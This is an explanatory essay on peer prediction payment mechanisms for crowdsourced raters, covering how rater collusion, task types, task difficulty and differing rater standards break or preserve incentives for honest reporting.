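CAH needs the signal probabilities for every task. Mandal and colleagues show that the designer can estimate them from the reports, in a version they call CAHR. Raters cannot profit by distorting the estimates, because no score matrix pays them more than the true one does when they are honest. For n labels and m tasks, the number of raters needed on each task is of the order of

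(n / ε²) × log(m / δ).

With that many raters, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no pair of strategies beats honesty by more than ε. If we ignore the theorem's unspecified constant, two labels and 100 tasks with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would require about 1,500 raters per task. When many tasks share a type, this number is divided by the square root of the number of tasks of each type, so 100 tasks of each type would reduce it to about 150.

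These figures may be optimistic. The theorem treats q raters on one task as about q² samples of the joint distribution of two raters' reports. But a thousand raters at one restaurant only show whether that restaurant serves wine. The matrix describes how often two raters would agree across restaurants of that kind, so the designer needs many restaurants to estimate it.

Several questions about the same place are unlikely to have independent answers. CCAH, the version of CAH for related questions, has similar guarantees under similar conditions. It needs a number of raters of the same order as CAH, provided they answer both questions in each pair.

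### The maps-platform simulation

Mandal and colleagues tested CAH on data from an unnamed popular maps platform. Its users answer questions about places with "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the simulation ignored the "not sure" answers. A task type was a combination of region, kind of business and question, such as whether cafes in one US state have free wifi. The data covered 51 regions, four kinds of business and 143 questions. Each of the 204 pairs of region and kind of business had an average of 102 questions, for a total of about 20,885 types. The simulation drew penalty tasks from other questions about the same kind of business in the same region.

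The comparison included two earlier mechanisms that need only one task. The robust peer truth serum pays 1/P(i) when two raters agree on answer i, and a mechanism by Kamble and colleagues pays 1/√P(i, i). Both therefore pay more for agreeing on an uncommon answer. The simulated raters reported honestly, always said "yes", always said "no", or tossed a coin.

When 80% of raters were honest and the other 20% all used one of the other strategies, honesty paid more under CAH and CAHR in all 204 pairs. Under both older mechanisms, tossing a coin could pay more than honesty, and under the robust peer truth serum, so could always saying "no". Under CAH, no mixture of honest raters and raters using one of these strategies earned more than a fully honest population. Under the older mechanisms, some mixtures with coin-tossers did, perhaps because a coin produces more of the uncommon, better-paid answers.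 Honest raters tended to earn more on factual questions than on subjective ones under CAH.

Mandal and colleagues simulated CAH, treating the platform's data as the true signal distributions, and did not use it to pay any raters. The platform gave users a point per contribution, up to five per place, whether or not anyone agreed with them, so some of the recorded answers may have been careless. The scores were also averages over all the questions about a kind of business. Honest answers can score highest on average and still score lower than dishonest ones on particular questions, and users can see which question they are answering.

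### Different rules for different questions

None of the simulated raters gave each question its usual answer, although that is the easiest strategy on such a platform because raters can see the question. The proofs don't cover this strategy either, because Mandal and colleagues assume that a rater uses the same rule for every task. They note that this assumption may lose generality when tasks differ, and leave other strategies for future work.

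The wine example shows that it does. Both raters say "no" to only 10% of Italian restaurants, whereas on two random tasks they would both say "no" 25% of the time. CAH therefore counts only a double "yes" as agreement on Italian restaurants and, by the same logic, only a double "no" on burger bars. In a large batch, the expected scores are:

| What the raters do | Penalties from the whole mixture | CAH | Penalties matched by type |
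|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.065 |
| One is honest, one reports the usual answer | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Both report the usual answer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

CAH makes the problem worse, because the lone rater now gains 0.16 by switching to the usual answer, up from 0.06. It also fails on the three-task counterexample, where two raters who agree to answer "no, yes, no" without looking earn 0.33, compared with 0.19 for answering honestly. CAH protects against raters who give one answer to everything, but a designer who expects raters to tell the questions apart still has to match the penalty tasks.

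The designer could also ask raters to report the type along with the judgment, which gives four possible reports, such as "Italian, yes". The usual theorems then apply again if the types are randomly mixed, but this doesn't help under correlated agreement. Two raters looking at the same task always name the same type, so the Delta matrix is positive for any two reports with the same type, even "Italian, yes" and "Italian, no". Honest raters earn 0.50, and so do raters who name the type and add its usual answer. The mechanism is still informed truthful, but it pays raters nothing extra for judging the task.

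Kong's determinant mechanism separates honest raters from those who always add the usual answer. A rater who always adds it never uses two of the four reports, so the table has empty rows and its determinant is zero. Honest raters earn a positive amount, but with eight tasks it averages about 2.5 millionths of a point, out of a maximum of one. To cover nine cents of effort per task, the designer would have to pay about $290,000 per point.

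Eight tasks is also the minimum. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, any mechanism of this kind needs at least twice as many tasks as there are signals. Such a mechanism cannot work if only Ann can see the types. If she has four possible signals and Ben has two, every mechanism that keeps her honest with a finite number of tasks pays her zero on average.

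### Rules that depend on the order of the tasks

A task's position in the list is also a visible feature. The prearranged pattern from earlier, "yes" to odd-numbered tasks and "no" to even-numbered ones, also scores higher than honest reporting on longer lists if raters see the tasks in the same order. With ten tasks it scores 0.56, because each task shares its answer with only four of the other nine. The score approaches 0.50 as the list grows.

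Zhang and Schoenebeck give this strategy as the reason for shuffling the tasks separately for each rater. But shuffling does not help with wine, since raters can recognize an Italian restaurant wherever it appears in the list.

The odd-even strategy seems to contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's claim that honest work is the best-paid equilibrium even when raters can choose a different strategy for each task. Their paper proves the claim in two theorems that make different assumptions.

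One theorem shows that honest work is an equilibrium even when a rater can treat each task differently. It assumes that all tasks have the same prior probability of "yes", that her report on each task carries equal weight in the penalties, and that she expects her peers to be honest and equally accurate on every task. Her total payment then splits into one term per report, and honesty maximises each term. The odd-even strategy earns zero against an honest peer, so it does not contradict the theorem. The theorem does not cover the wine example because its tasks have different priors.

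The other theorem, that no equilibrium pays more, also assumes that tasks are "apriori equivalent". In the proof, this means that a rater is equally likely to report "yes" on each of her tasks. She may skip the work on one task, as long as each task is equally likely to be the one she skips. An odd-even rater always says "yes" to task 1 and never to task 2, so the theorem does not cover her. Dasgupta and Ghosh's claim about different strategies therefore holds in full for a single rater who deviates, but for raters who deviate together it holds only under the equivalence assumption.

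### Rules that use what the rater saw on other tasks

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a rater's report on a task can depend only on her judgment of that task. Zhang and Schoenebeck allow more general task-dependent strategies, in which each report can depend on everything the rater perceived in the batch. They think this is realistic, since people taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter many times in a row, and graders compare the assignments in front of them.

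When raters can see that tasks differ, honesty may stop being the best reply under the correlated agreement scoring rule. In one example, Ann and Ben both do the same two tasks. The designer picks one at random as the shared task, then compares Ann's report on it with Ben's report on that task and with his report on the other. Zhang and Schoenebeck found by computer search that Ann can gain by misreporting when there are three labels.

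The invented essay grades from earlier also show this. In that example, "weak" and "middling" count as agreeing with each other but not with "strong". Suppose Ann finds essay A weak and essay B middling. The probability that Ben gives a grade below "strong" is 0.97 for essay A and 0.82 for essay B. If Ann is honest, she gains 0.15 when essay A is the shared task and loses 0.15 when essay B is, for an average of zero. If she reports essay B as "strong", she gains 0.15 either way. Because she can tell that B is the better essay, she can raise her score by exaggerating the difference.

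Zhang and Schoenebeck fix this by taking Ben's other report from a task Ann has not done, so nothing she has seen helps her predict it. The designer shuffles the tasks separately for each rater, picks a joint task that both have done and a disjoint task that only Ben has done, and scores Ann's report on the joint task against Ben's two reports. If the designer uses the scoring rule of an existing truthful mechanism, honesty becomes a best reply to an honest peer, even when raters can choose reporting rules that use the whole batch. But two raters who use such reporting rules might still earn more than an honest pair.

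To rule that out, they designed the matching agreement mechanism. Let i be Ann's report on the joint task, j Ben's report on the same task, and k his report on the disjoint task. Ann's score is the sign of

Γ(i, j, k) = P(i, j) × P(k) − P(i, k) × P(j),

where P(j) and P(k) are the overall frequencies of Ben's signals. She earns 1 if j is more likely than k to be the report on the task she saw, loses 1 if k is more likely, and otherwise gets zero. If she grades an essay "weak", for instance, and Ben's reports are "weak" on the joint task and "middling" on the disjoint one, she earns 1. Correlated agreement would give her nothing here, since it treats the two grades alike.

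The proof pairs each case in which Ben perceives j on the joint task and k on the disjoint one with a case in which he perceives them the other way round. Exchanging his two reports reverses the sign of the score, so each pair of cases contributes Γ(i, j, k) multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Honest reporting makes that number equal to the sign of Γ, which maximizes the contribution whatever the raters saw on their other tasks. No pair of strategies can therefore score higher than honest reporting, and a rater whose reports do not depend on her signals earns zero. To estimate the probabilities, the designer needs a number of tasks of the same order as for correlated agreement, which grows with the cube of the number of labels.

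Under Kong's mechanism, honesty is also a best reply to a peer who uses the same rule on every task, but Frongillo shows that many other strategies tie with it. With three labels, Ann could report honestly on one of the two sets of tasks and rotate the labels on the other (A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A) without losing anything. These ties break easily, and Frongillo notes that the mechanism is generally no longer truthful if raters perceive a value on a continuous scale and have to convert it into a label.

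Matching agreement does not solve the problem of visible types, because it still assumes that raters can tell tasks apart only by their signals. In the wine example, two raters who report the usual answer earn 0.50 under matching agreement, while honest raters earn 0.18, the same as under the original rule. If the designer runs the mechanism separately for Italian restaurants and burger bars, raters who report the usual answer earn zero and honest raters earn 0.065. Combining the two repairs deals with both visible types and rules that use the whole batch, as long as raters can't see finer differences within a type. Zhang and Schoenebeck leave correlated tasks as an open problem.

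*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) still assumes independent draws from one distribution and a fixed rule for each rater. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), where the raters are language models answering yes/no questions, makes the same assumptions. It defends the fixed rule by arguing that the tasks are structurally identical and give the raters no task-specific information to adapt to. But a language model has to read a question to answer it, so it has that information if the questions are visibly different in kind.

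## What goes wrong when some tasks are harder than others?

Italian restaurants and burger bars differed in their usual answer, but tasks can also differ only in how often raters get them right. Suppose half the tasks in a batch are easy, and raters judge them correctly 95% of the time. The other half are hard, and raters judge them correctly only 55% of the time. The true answer is "yes" half the time for both kinds, so knowing a task's difficulty doesn't help anyone guess its answer.

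### Dependent errors without copying

Each rater is right on 75% of the batch. If their errors were independent given the truth, both would be wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of tasks. But both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy tasks and 20.25% of the hard ones, which averages 10.25%. This happens even though neither has copied the other, because an error by Ann makes it more likely that the task is hard, which raises the probability that Ben is also wrong from 25% to 41%. The difference between 10.25% and 6.25%, four percentage points, equals the variance of accuracy across tasks and counts as shared error in the covariance decomposition.

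If raters can't tell how hard a task is before they do the work, the tasks are still independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee for honest reporting still holds. Two honest raters' reports match 70.5% of the time on the same task and 50% of the time on different tasks, so their average score is the difference, 0.205. Raters who were right 75% of the time on every task would average only 0.125.

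But as with other shared errors, agreement now overstates accuracy. A designer who assumed the Dawid–Skene model would infer from 0.205 that each rater was right about 82% of the time, and would expect a majority vote of three raters to be right on 91% of tasks. The vote is actually right on only 78%.

The scores can also rank a less accurate rater above a more accurate one. Suppose Carol is right 80% of the time on every task, easy or hard. Paired with Ben, she scores 0.15, while Ann, who is right 75% of the time overall, scores 0.205. Carol is much better than Ann on the hard tasks, but Ben's answers there are so noisy that this advantage barely raises her score.

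### Why raters skip the hard tasks

Raters can often see that a task will be hard, because the image is blurred or the essay is long. They can then decide task by task whether to do the work. If that work costs nine cents a task, as before, the two kinds compare as follows:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for honest work | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| Price per point that covers the effort | $0.22 | $18 |
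| Bonus tasks before the expected total is two standard deviations above zero | about 8 | about 80,000 |

Taking the penalty tasks from the same level of difficulty doesn't change these scores, because raters say "yes" half the time at both levels. Ann is tempted to leave out a judgment she has already made, but she has no reason to misreport it, since Ben is still slightly more likely than not to agree with it.

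Suppose the designer pays 44 cents per point, which covers the effort at the average score of 0.205. Honest work then earns about 18 cents on an easy task and 0.2 cents on a hard one. If Ann tosses a coin on the hard tasks, she loses about 1% of her pay and saves half the work. If Ben does the same, Ann earns nothing by working on the hard tasks, so neither has a reason to start working on them again. Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem about raters who can treat each task differently doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each peer is equally accurate on every task.

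Labels that are right only 55% of the time are still worth protecting, because a majority vote of about 270 of them is right 95% of the time, as often as a single label on an easy task. A majority vote of coin tosses is right only half the time, however many there are. The hard cases may also be the ones the buyer most needs help with. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) analyses thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists checked for early decay. The dentists agreed surprisingly little, especially on X-rays where at least one of them saw decay.

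### Models that include difficulty

Statisticians who combine labels from several raters can give each task its own difficulty. The raters' errors are then independent once both the truth and the difficulty are fixed. In the example, two raters are both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 of the easy tasks, as independence implies.

The main models differ in how they turn difficulty into a probability of being right:

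| Model | Probability that the rater is right | Unknowns per task, besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene with one accuracy per rater | p | 0 |
| Generalised Dawid–Skene | c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) | 1 |
| GLAD | 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)) | 1 |
| Item response theory, three-parameter version | g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−d(a − b))) | 3 |

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to know how able a student is and how hard a question is. In the formula, a is the rater's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The discrimination d measures how sharply the task separates raters with ability above b from those below it, and g is the probability of guessing the right answer. Han and colleagues combine this with the Dawid–Skene model by giving each rater two abilities, one for tasks where the truth is "yes" and one for tasks where it is "no".

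*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) proposed GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which multiplies a rater's expertise α by the task's easiness β. As β approaches zero, even an expert's accuracy falls toward 50%. A rater with α = 1 would match the example if β were 2.94 for easy tasks and 0.20 for hard ones.

In the generalised Dawid–Skene model, a task can look like a "yes" to one rater and a "no" to another. A rater perceives the task correctly with probability c, then reports what she perceived with probability p. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the average of 1/(2c − 1)². If all the errors in the example come from the task, a hard task needs 81 times as many labels as an easy one.

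They therefore collect a few labels on every task, settle the tasks with clear results, and send more raters to the rest. In the example, this takes roughly half as many labels as giving every task the number a hard one needs. They don't need to know which tasks are hard, but they do need to know roughly how difficulty is distributed. They also pay a fixed fee per label and don't consider incentives. If raters were paid based on agreement, anyone recruited in a later round would know that her tasks were probably hard.

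None of these three difficulty models can describe Ann and Carol, because Ann is better than Carol on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. The models assume that a rater who is better than another on one task is better on all of them. *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out the same assumption in several earlier models.

### How many labels do these models need?

*Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) explains that a task's difficulty is much harder to estimate than a rater's skill, because tasks usually far outnumber raters. One rater may label hundreds of tasks, while each task gets only a few labels.

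The Dawid–Skene model can overfit even without difficulty terms. In *TrueLabel + Confusions*, Liu and Wang (2012) found this in data from search-engine judges when ratings were scarce. With 148 judges and five grades, the model had 2,964 free parameters to estimate from 6,008 ratings. Han and colleagues' model adds three unknowns for every task. Five yes/no labels can't determine three numbers for one X-ray, so the estimates also depend on prior assumptions about which values are plausible.

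Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on simulated data with between 4 and 20 raters, each labelling 2,000 images. Its estimates of rater skill and image difficulty got closer to the true values as the number of raters grew. In another simulation, 50 raters labelled 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote.

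That gain came from an extreme case. All raters were perfect on easy images, while on hard ones "good" raters were right 95% of the time and "bad" raters 54%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but at that ratio a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The reported errors fit the reverse ratio, about two good raters and 48 bad ones. The easy images make the bad raters look better than they are, so a model that ignores difficulty gives their votes on hard images too much weight.

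The advantage is less clear on real data. Whitehill and colleagues collected 3,572 labels on whether 160 photographs showed genuine smiles of enjoyment. GLAD agreed with the experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 72%. But GLAD also estimates raters' skill, so this comparison doesn't show how much the difficulty term contributed.

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, separated the effects of rater skill and question difficulty. On 800 questions about whether one sentence implies another, with ten labels each, a model with both skill and difficulty was right 93% of the time, as was a similar model with skill alone. A model with difficulty alone was right 89% of the time, slightly below majority vote at 90%. On two other datasets with ten labels per item, the more complex models brought no gain. A fourth dataset,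 with a median of seven labels per item and sometimes only one, was too sparse for the difficulty models.

Ten labels per task would be a lot for peer prediction, which can work with two raters on each shared task.

### Does any payment mechanism account for difficulty?

The CAH mechanism of Mandal and colleagues gives each task its own signal probabilities, so its theorem formally covers the easy/hard example. But CAH uses those probabilities only to decide which reports count as agreement. In this example, it would reward identical reports on every task, as the original mechanism does, and pay the same 0.405 and 0.005. Its guarantee also doesn't cover raters who work on easy tasks and guess on hard ones, just as it didn't cover raters who gave each question its usual answer. Mandal and colleagues left a version for generalised Dawid–Skene models to future work.

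*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) describes a mechanism by Kamble and colleagues that also comes close. It handles yes/no tasks that each belong to one of a fixed number of hidden types, which could be levels of difficulty. Its guarantee requires many raters, a number of tasks that grows without limit, and a strong regularity assumption about how signals arise.

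No peer prediction mechanism with a proved guarantee appears to estimate each task's difficulty and use it to set the payments. The 2026 papers on multi-task mechanisms described earlier, such as Frongillo's, still treat tasks as alike beforehand. Witt and colleagues let a rater decide separately for each task whether to make an effort, but assume that she can't tell tasks apart before seeing her signals. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies people who label data for training language models and gives each of them a single level of commitment, so it can't represent someone who works hard on easy comparisons and guesses on difficult ones.

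### Paying more for hard tasks

With an estimate of difficulty, the designer would know how much to raise the price, but Ben's label on a hard task would be no more informative. The designer could instead compare Ann's report with the majority report of many peers. If that majority were always right, her expected score on a hard task would rise from 0.005 to 0.05. It couldn't go higher, because working only raises her accuracy from 50% to 55%. The price needed to cover her effort would fall from $18 to $1.80 per point, which is still eight times the price for an easy task with a single peer.

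Economic theory gives some support to raising the price. In the model of *A robust measure of complexity* (2025), people put more effort into the simpler of two tasks when rewards are small and into the harder one when rewards are large. But a high price also raises the reward for cheating. At $18 per point, an honest rater earns an average of nine cents on a hard task, while two raters who answer according to the first letter of a file name can earn $9 without looking at the task.

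The designer also has to find the hard tasks. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this from the labels alone. (Neither is the Mandal or Kong mentioned earlier.) The algorithm compares the pattern of labels on each pair of tasks and sorts the tasks into two groups. Each rater can have any accuracy on easy tasks and any accuracy on hard ones, so the model can describe both Ann and Carol. If every rater labels every task, the number of raters needed to sort the tasks perfectly grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

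This result assumes that raters' strengths on easy and hard tasks aren't proportional. If all raters are alike, as in the original example, only a weaker theorem applies, which allows some tasks to be put in the wrong group. The algorithm then relies mainly on how lopsided the vote is. With ten raters per task, a designer who calls a task easy when at least eight agree would put 13% of the hard tasks in the easy group.

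Sorting is much worse with two raters per task. If the designer calls a task easy when its two raters agree, 36% of the tasks in the easy group are really hard, and raters who recognise them will still skip them. In the hard group, 16% of the tasks are really easy. At $18 per point, honest work on one of these earns $7.29, and this raises the average payment in the hard group to about $1.25 per label for nine cents' worth of effort.

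Raters can exploit this by making easy tasks look hard. If their own disagreement puts a task in the better-paid group, they can disagree on purpose in a first round and collect the higher price later. The designer can use different raters for sorting and scoring, so that no one affects the price of her own tasks. Separate raters are necessary anyway, because two raters whose disagreement put a task in the hard group would always lose the bonus on that task. This stops a rater acting alone, but a group with members in both rounds can still manipulate the sorting.

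Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the raters' answers. Raters check an AI assistant's output, and the designer can offer a larger bonus on tasks where the assistant is less confident. The bonus applies only to a small random share of tasks, where the designer knows the right answer and has made the assistant give a wrong one. In their simplest model, a rater's effort is proportional to the share of such tasks times the value the rater places on the bonus, so a larger bonus draws more effort.

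The designer compares these reports with known answers, so a hard task keeps its value even if other raters also find it hard. But the designer needs correct answers to some of the hard tasks, and those answers may be expensive to obtain. The assistant's confidence may also be a poor guide to which tasks people find difficult.

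## What goes wrong when raters have different confusion matrices?

Raters can differ even when the tasks are alike. Some make more mistakes. Some use the scale differently, so one teacher's "middling" essay is another's "weak" one. Others differ in taste, so two people who understand a headline equally well may disagree about whether it is offensive. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a course with accurate graders, an "extremal" grader who gives only As and Es, and a "contrarian" grader who gives good essays bad grades and vice versa. When raters differ in taste, there may be no true answer, and the rows of a confusion matrix then represent some hidden feature of the task.

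### Two labels: differences in accuracy are harmless

In the covariance formula from earlier, each rater contributes one factor, which is the probability that she says "yes" when the answer is "yes" minus the probability that she says "yes" when it is "no". *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino et al., 2013) proves the formula for raters whose errors are independent given the truth. A rater beats chance if her factor is positive, and if both raters do, their covariance is positive too. With two labels, the two matching entries of the Delta matrix equal the covariance and the two mismatched entries equal its negative. Every pair of raters who beat chance therefore has the same pattern of signs, and rewarding identical reports is right for all of them.

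The result holds even when raters have very different standards. Suppose half the posts on a forum are violations. Ann is strict and flags 95% of violations, but also 40% of harmless posts. Ben is lenient and flags 50% of violations and only 2% of harmless posts. Overall, Ann flags 67.5% of posts and Ben flags 26%. Honest reporting still earns them 0.13 on average, and neither can gain by moving toward the other's standard.

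Beating chance is different from being right more than half the time. If nine posts in ten are harmless, a rater who flags 10% of harmless posts and only 5% of violations is right 81.5% of the time. But her factor is negative because she flags violations less often than harmless posts, so with a competent peer she loses points by reporting honestly and would gain points by reversing every report. A rater who flags every violation but also 60% of harmless posts is right only 46% of the time, yet with the same peer she scores highest by reporting honestly.

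Differences in accuracy affect how much raters earn. If the truth is evenly split, a rater who is right 80% of the time scores 0.24 on average with a 90% peer and 0.06 with a 60% peer. At 50 cents per point, she earns three cents with the weaker peer, for effort that costs her nine. Pairing raters at random makes this fairer, since her expected score then depends on the average of her peers' factors. As long as that average is positive, she still has an incentive to report honestly, even if some peers do worse than chance.

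### Three or more labels: strict and lenient graders

With three or more labels, beating chance no longer determines the signs of the Delta matrix. In the earlier essay example, "weak" and "middling" tended to occur together, and two raters who merged them earned more than honest ones. Shnayder and colleagues show that this is a general problem with rewarding only identical labels. If the Delta matrix is symmetric and two different labels have a positive entry, raters who report one label for both add that entry to their score twice. A negative diagonal entry creates the same problem, because its row sums to zero and must therefore contain a positive entry elsewhere.

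Shnayder and colleagues expect no such entries when the labels are quite distinct, as when raters say whether an animal swims, flies or walks.

In that essay example, the raters gained only if both of them merged the two grades. When graders use the scale differently, one of them can gain alone. Suppose essays are weak, middling or strong equally often. Ann is lenient, and perceives 40% of weak essays as middling and 40% of middling ones as strong. Ben is strict, and perceives 40% of strong essays as middling and 40% of middling ones as weak. They make no other mistakes, so each is right 73% of the time. If their errors are independent given the truth, their Delta matrix is:

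| | Ben: weak | Ben: middling | Ben: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: weak | 0.107 | −0.067 | −0.040 |
| Ann: middling | 0.058 | 0.009 | −0.067 |
| Ann: strong | −0.164 | 0.058 | 0.107 |

If only identical labels count, honest reporting earns an average of 0.22. But when Ann finds an essay middling, Ben is more likely to find it weak. If she reports "weak" for every essay she finds middling, the average rises to 0.27 while Ben stays honest. If Ben also reports "strong" for every essay he finds middling, it rises to 0.33, and neither of them uses the middle grade.

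*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) uses a weaker condition than Shnayder and colleagues do. A rater's beliefs are self-predicting if perceiving a label raises the probability that a peer perceives it by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other label. The probabilities of neighbouring grades can therefore rise together, as in the earlier essay example. If the designer pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the label is, a rater with such beliefs does best by reporting honestly when the peer does too. Ann's beliefs fail even this condition. When she finds an essay middling, the probability that Ben finds it weak rises from 47% to 64%, while the probability that he finds it middling rises only from 33% to 36%.

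Correlated agreement works for Ann and Ben if the designer uses the signs in their own table. Honest reporting then earns 0.34, the sum of the positive entries. But the same score matrix would be wrong for other pairs. For two lenient graders, the entry for "weak" and "middling" is positive and the entry for "middling" and "strong" is negative. For two strict graders, these signs are reversed. If the designer learned the matrix from lenient graders and applied it to Ann and Ben, honest reporting would earn 0.21, and Ben could raise this to 0.33 by writing "strong" whenever he found an essay middling.

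Raters may have different numbers of labels, as when Ann gives films up to five stars and Ben only says whether he liked them. Any mechanism that keeps Ann honest with a fixed number of tasks then pays her zero on average, as it did when only she could see the task types. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* offers a partial solution that uses four tasks. Its payment depends only on which of a rater's own reports are equal, so the two scales don't need to be matched. The payment is positive on average whenever the honest ratings are related. It deters raters from shuffling their labels or ignoring the film, but not from merging labels. In one example, a rater with three labels raises the expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by merging two of them.

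### Two communities with opposite tastes

With only two labels, differences in taste can still make honesty unprofitable. Suppose raters say whether posts are offensive, and they belong to two communities that hold 70% and 30% of the raters. Within either community, the Delta entries are 0.15 for matching labels and −0.15 for different ones. Across communities, they are −0.10 for matching labels and 0.10 for different ones. (Agarwal and colleagues use these entries in an example with two groups.)

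If only identical labels count, two honest raters from the same community earn 0.30, and two from different communities lose 0.20. With random pairing, an honest majority rater expects 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.15, while an honest minority rater expects 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.05. The minority rater would earn 0.05 by reversing all her reports, even if everyone else stayed honest. With these entries, honesty would earn her the most only if her community held more than 40% of the raters.

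Once other minority raters reverse their reports, she has even more reason to join them. If they all reverse, she earns 0.23 by reversing too and loses 0.23 by reporting honestly. The designer then sees a broad consensus and no sign that the minority disagrees.

| Scoring rule and behaviour | Majority rater | Minority rater |
|---|---|---|
| Identical labels count, everyone honest | 0.15 | −0.05 |
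| Identical labels count, minority reverses its reports | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Separate score matrix for each pair of communities, everyone honest | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The last row uses the signs of each pair's own Delta matrix. Two raters from the same community score when they agree, and two from different communities score when they disagree. Minority raters can then earn 0.23 by reporting what they think.

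Estimating a single matrix from everyone's reports would not reveal the problem. If both communities use each label half the time, the average entry for matching labels is 0.045. Because this is positive, correlated agreement would still reward identical labels and penalise the minority.

The communities must be reacting to partly different things in the posts. If they were judging one hidden yes/no feature in opposite ways, with raters alike within each community and errors independent given that feature, the covariance formula would make the entries across communities 0.15 in size as well.

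### What Radanovic and Faltings ruled out

To use a separate matrix for each pair of raters, the designer needs to know how the two raters' labels are related. *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2015) examines what is possible without this knowledge. In its model, raters evaluate many objects that look alike before evaluation, and their opinions are independent given an object's type. The designer doesn't know how common each type is or how raters perceive it, and raters can hold any private beliefs about these probabilities.

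Their proposition states that if raters perceive objects in different ways, no mechanism can make honest reporting a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who misreports while the others are honest earns strictly less. Their introduction states the result more narrowly, for questions with more than two labels and for minimal mechanisms, which ask only for the labels. They explain that Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this result by allowing only two labels and making additional assumptions.

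The proof compares two raters with opposite beliefs about their peers. Suppose films are equally likely to be good or bad. Ann believes her peers tend to share her opinion, and Ben believes his tend to hold the opposite one. If Ben reports honestly, he expects to match his peers as often as Ann would if she swapped "good" and "bad" in all her reports. So any payment rule that strictly lowers Ann's expected payment when she swaps strictly raises Ben's when he does. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every rater does better than chance, which excludes raters like Ben.

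*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* reaches a similar conclusion without using private beliefs. If a payment must deter every distortion of a rater's signals, whatever their distribution, then consistently relabelling the signals can't change her expected payment. If a swap lowered the payment under one distribution, swapping back would raise it under another.

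Different beliefs alone do not cause the impossibility. Radanovic and Faltings give a strict mechanism for raters who perceive objects in the same way but hold different beliefs. If Ann labels a film "good", the designer finds other films that someone else labelled "good" and looks at how further raters labelled them. Those further labels serve as Ann's prediction of Ben's label, and she earns more when the prediction is accurate. The designer needs labels for at least twice as many other films as there are possible labels.

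One proposed mechanism for raters who perceive objects differently also asks for predictions. Each rater labels films one at a time and predicts how others will label each one. She is paid for accurate predictions, and loses a bonus if she gives two films the same label but her predictions for them differ by more than a random threshold. Her best response is to use her labels consistently, with one label for each opinion. Swapping two labels throughout is also consistent, so honesty is only a weak equilibrium.

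Agarwal and colleagues collect only labels and use reports on many tasks to estimate how raters' signals are related. Having many tasks allows informed truthfulness, a weaker guarantee than strict honesty, provided each pair of raters has its own correct score matrix. It doesn't make honesty strict, since Radanovic and Faltings already assumed many objects. If Ben swaps two labels throughout, the estimated matrix changes to match, and he earns the same. The designer gives up the strict penalty for relabelling but still rewards raters for doing the work.

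### Can the designer learn a matrix for every pair?

With two labels, a few shared tasks may be enough. In the taste example, raters from different communities disagree on 70% of posts if each label is equally common, so fifteen shared posts will show more disagreements than agreements about 95% of the time. But two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of tasks when the truth is evenly split, so getting their sign right 95% of the time takes about 1,700 shared tasks.

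More labels require more data. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the number of shared tasks needed to estimate one pair's joint distribution is of the order of

(n² / γ²) × log(1/δ),

where n is the number of labels, γ is the total error allowed across all the entries, and δ is the allowed probability of a larger error. With five grades and a total error of 0.1, that is about 2,500 shared tasks, leaving out the logarithm and the unspecified constant.

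Most pairs of raters share far fewer tasks than this. Suppose 1,000 raters each label 100 tasks, chosen at random from 10,000. On average, each task gets ten labels and two raters share only one task. For pairs to share 15 tasks on average, each rater would have to label about 390, and the designer would have to buy 39 labels per task. For them to share 2,500, each rater would have to label half of all the tasks, and the designer would have to buy 500 labels per task.

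Agarwal and colleagues say that the number of samples needed to learn all the matrices grows with the square of the number of raters, because the number of pairs does (1,000 raters form 499,500 pairs). That count treats each pair's data separately. If all the raters label the same tasks, every task provides data on every pair, and the total number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of raters. But each rater still has to label thousands of tasks, and the designer pays for far more labels per task than are needed to determine the answers.

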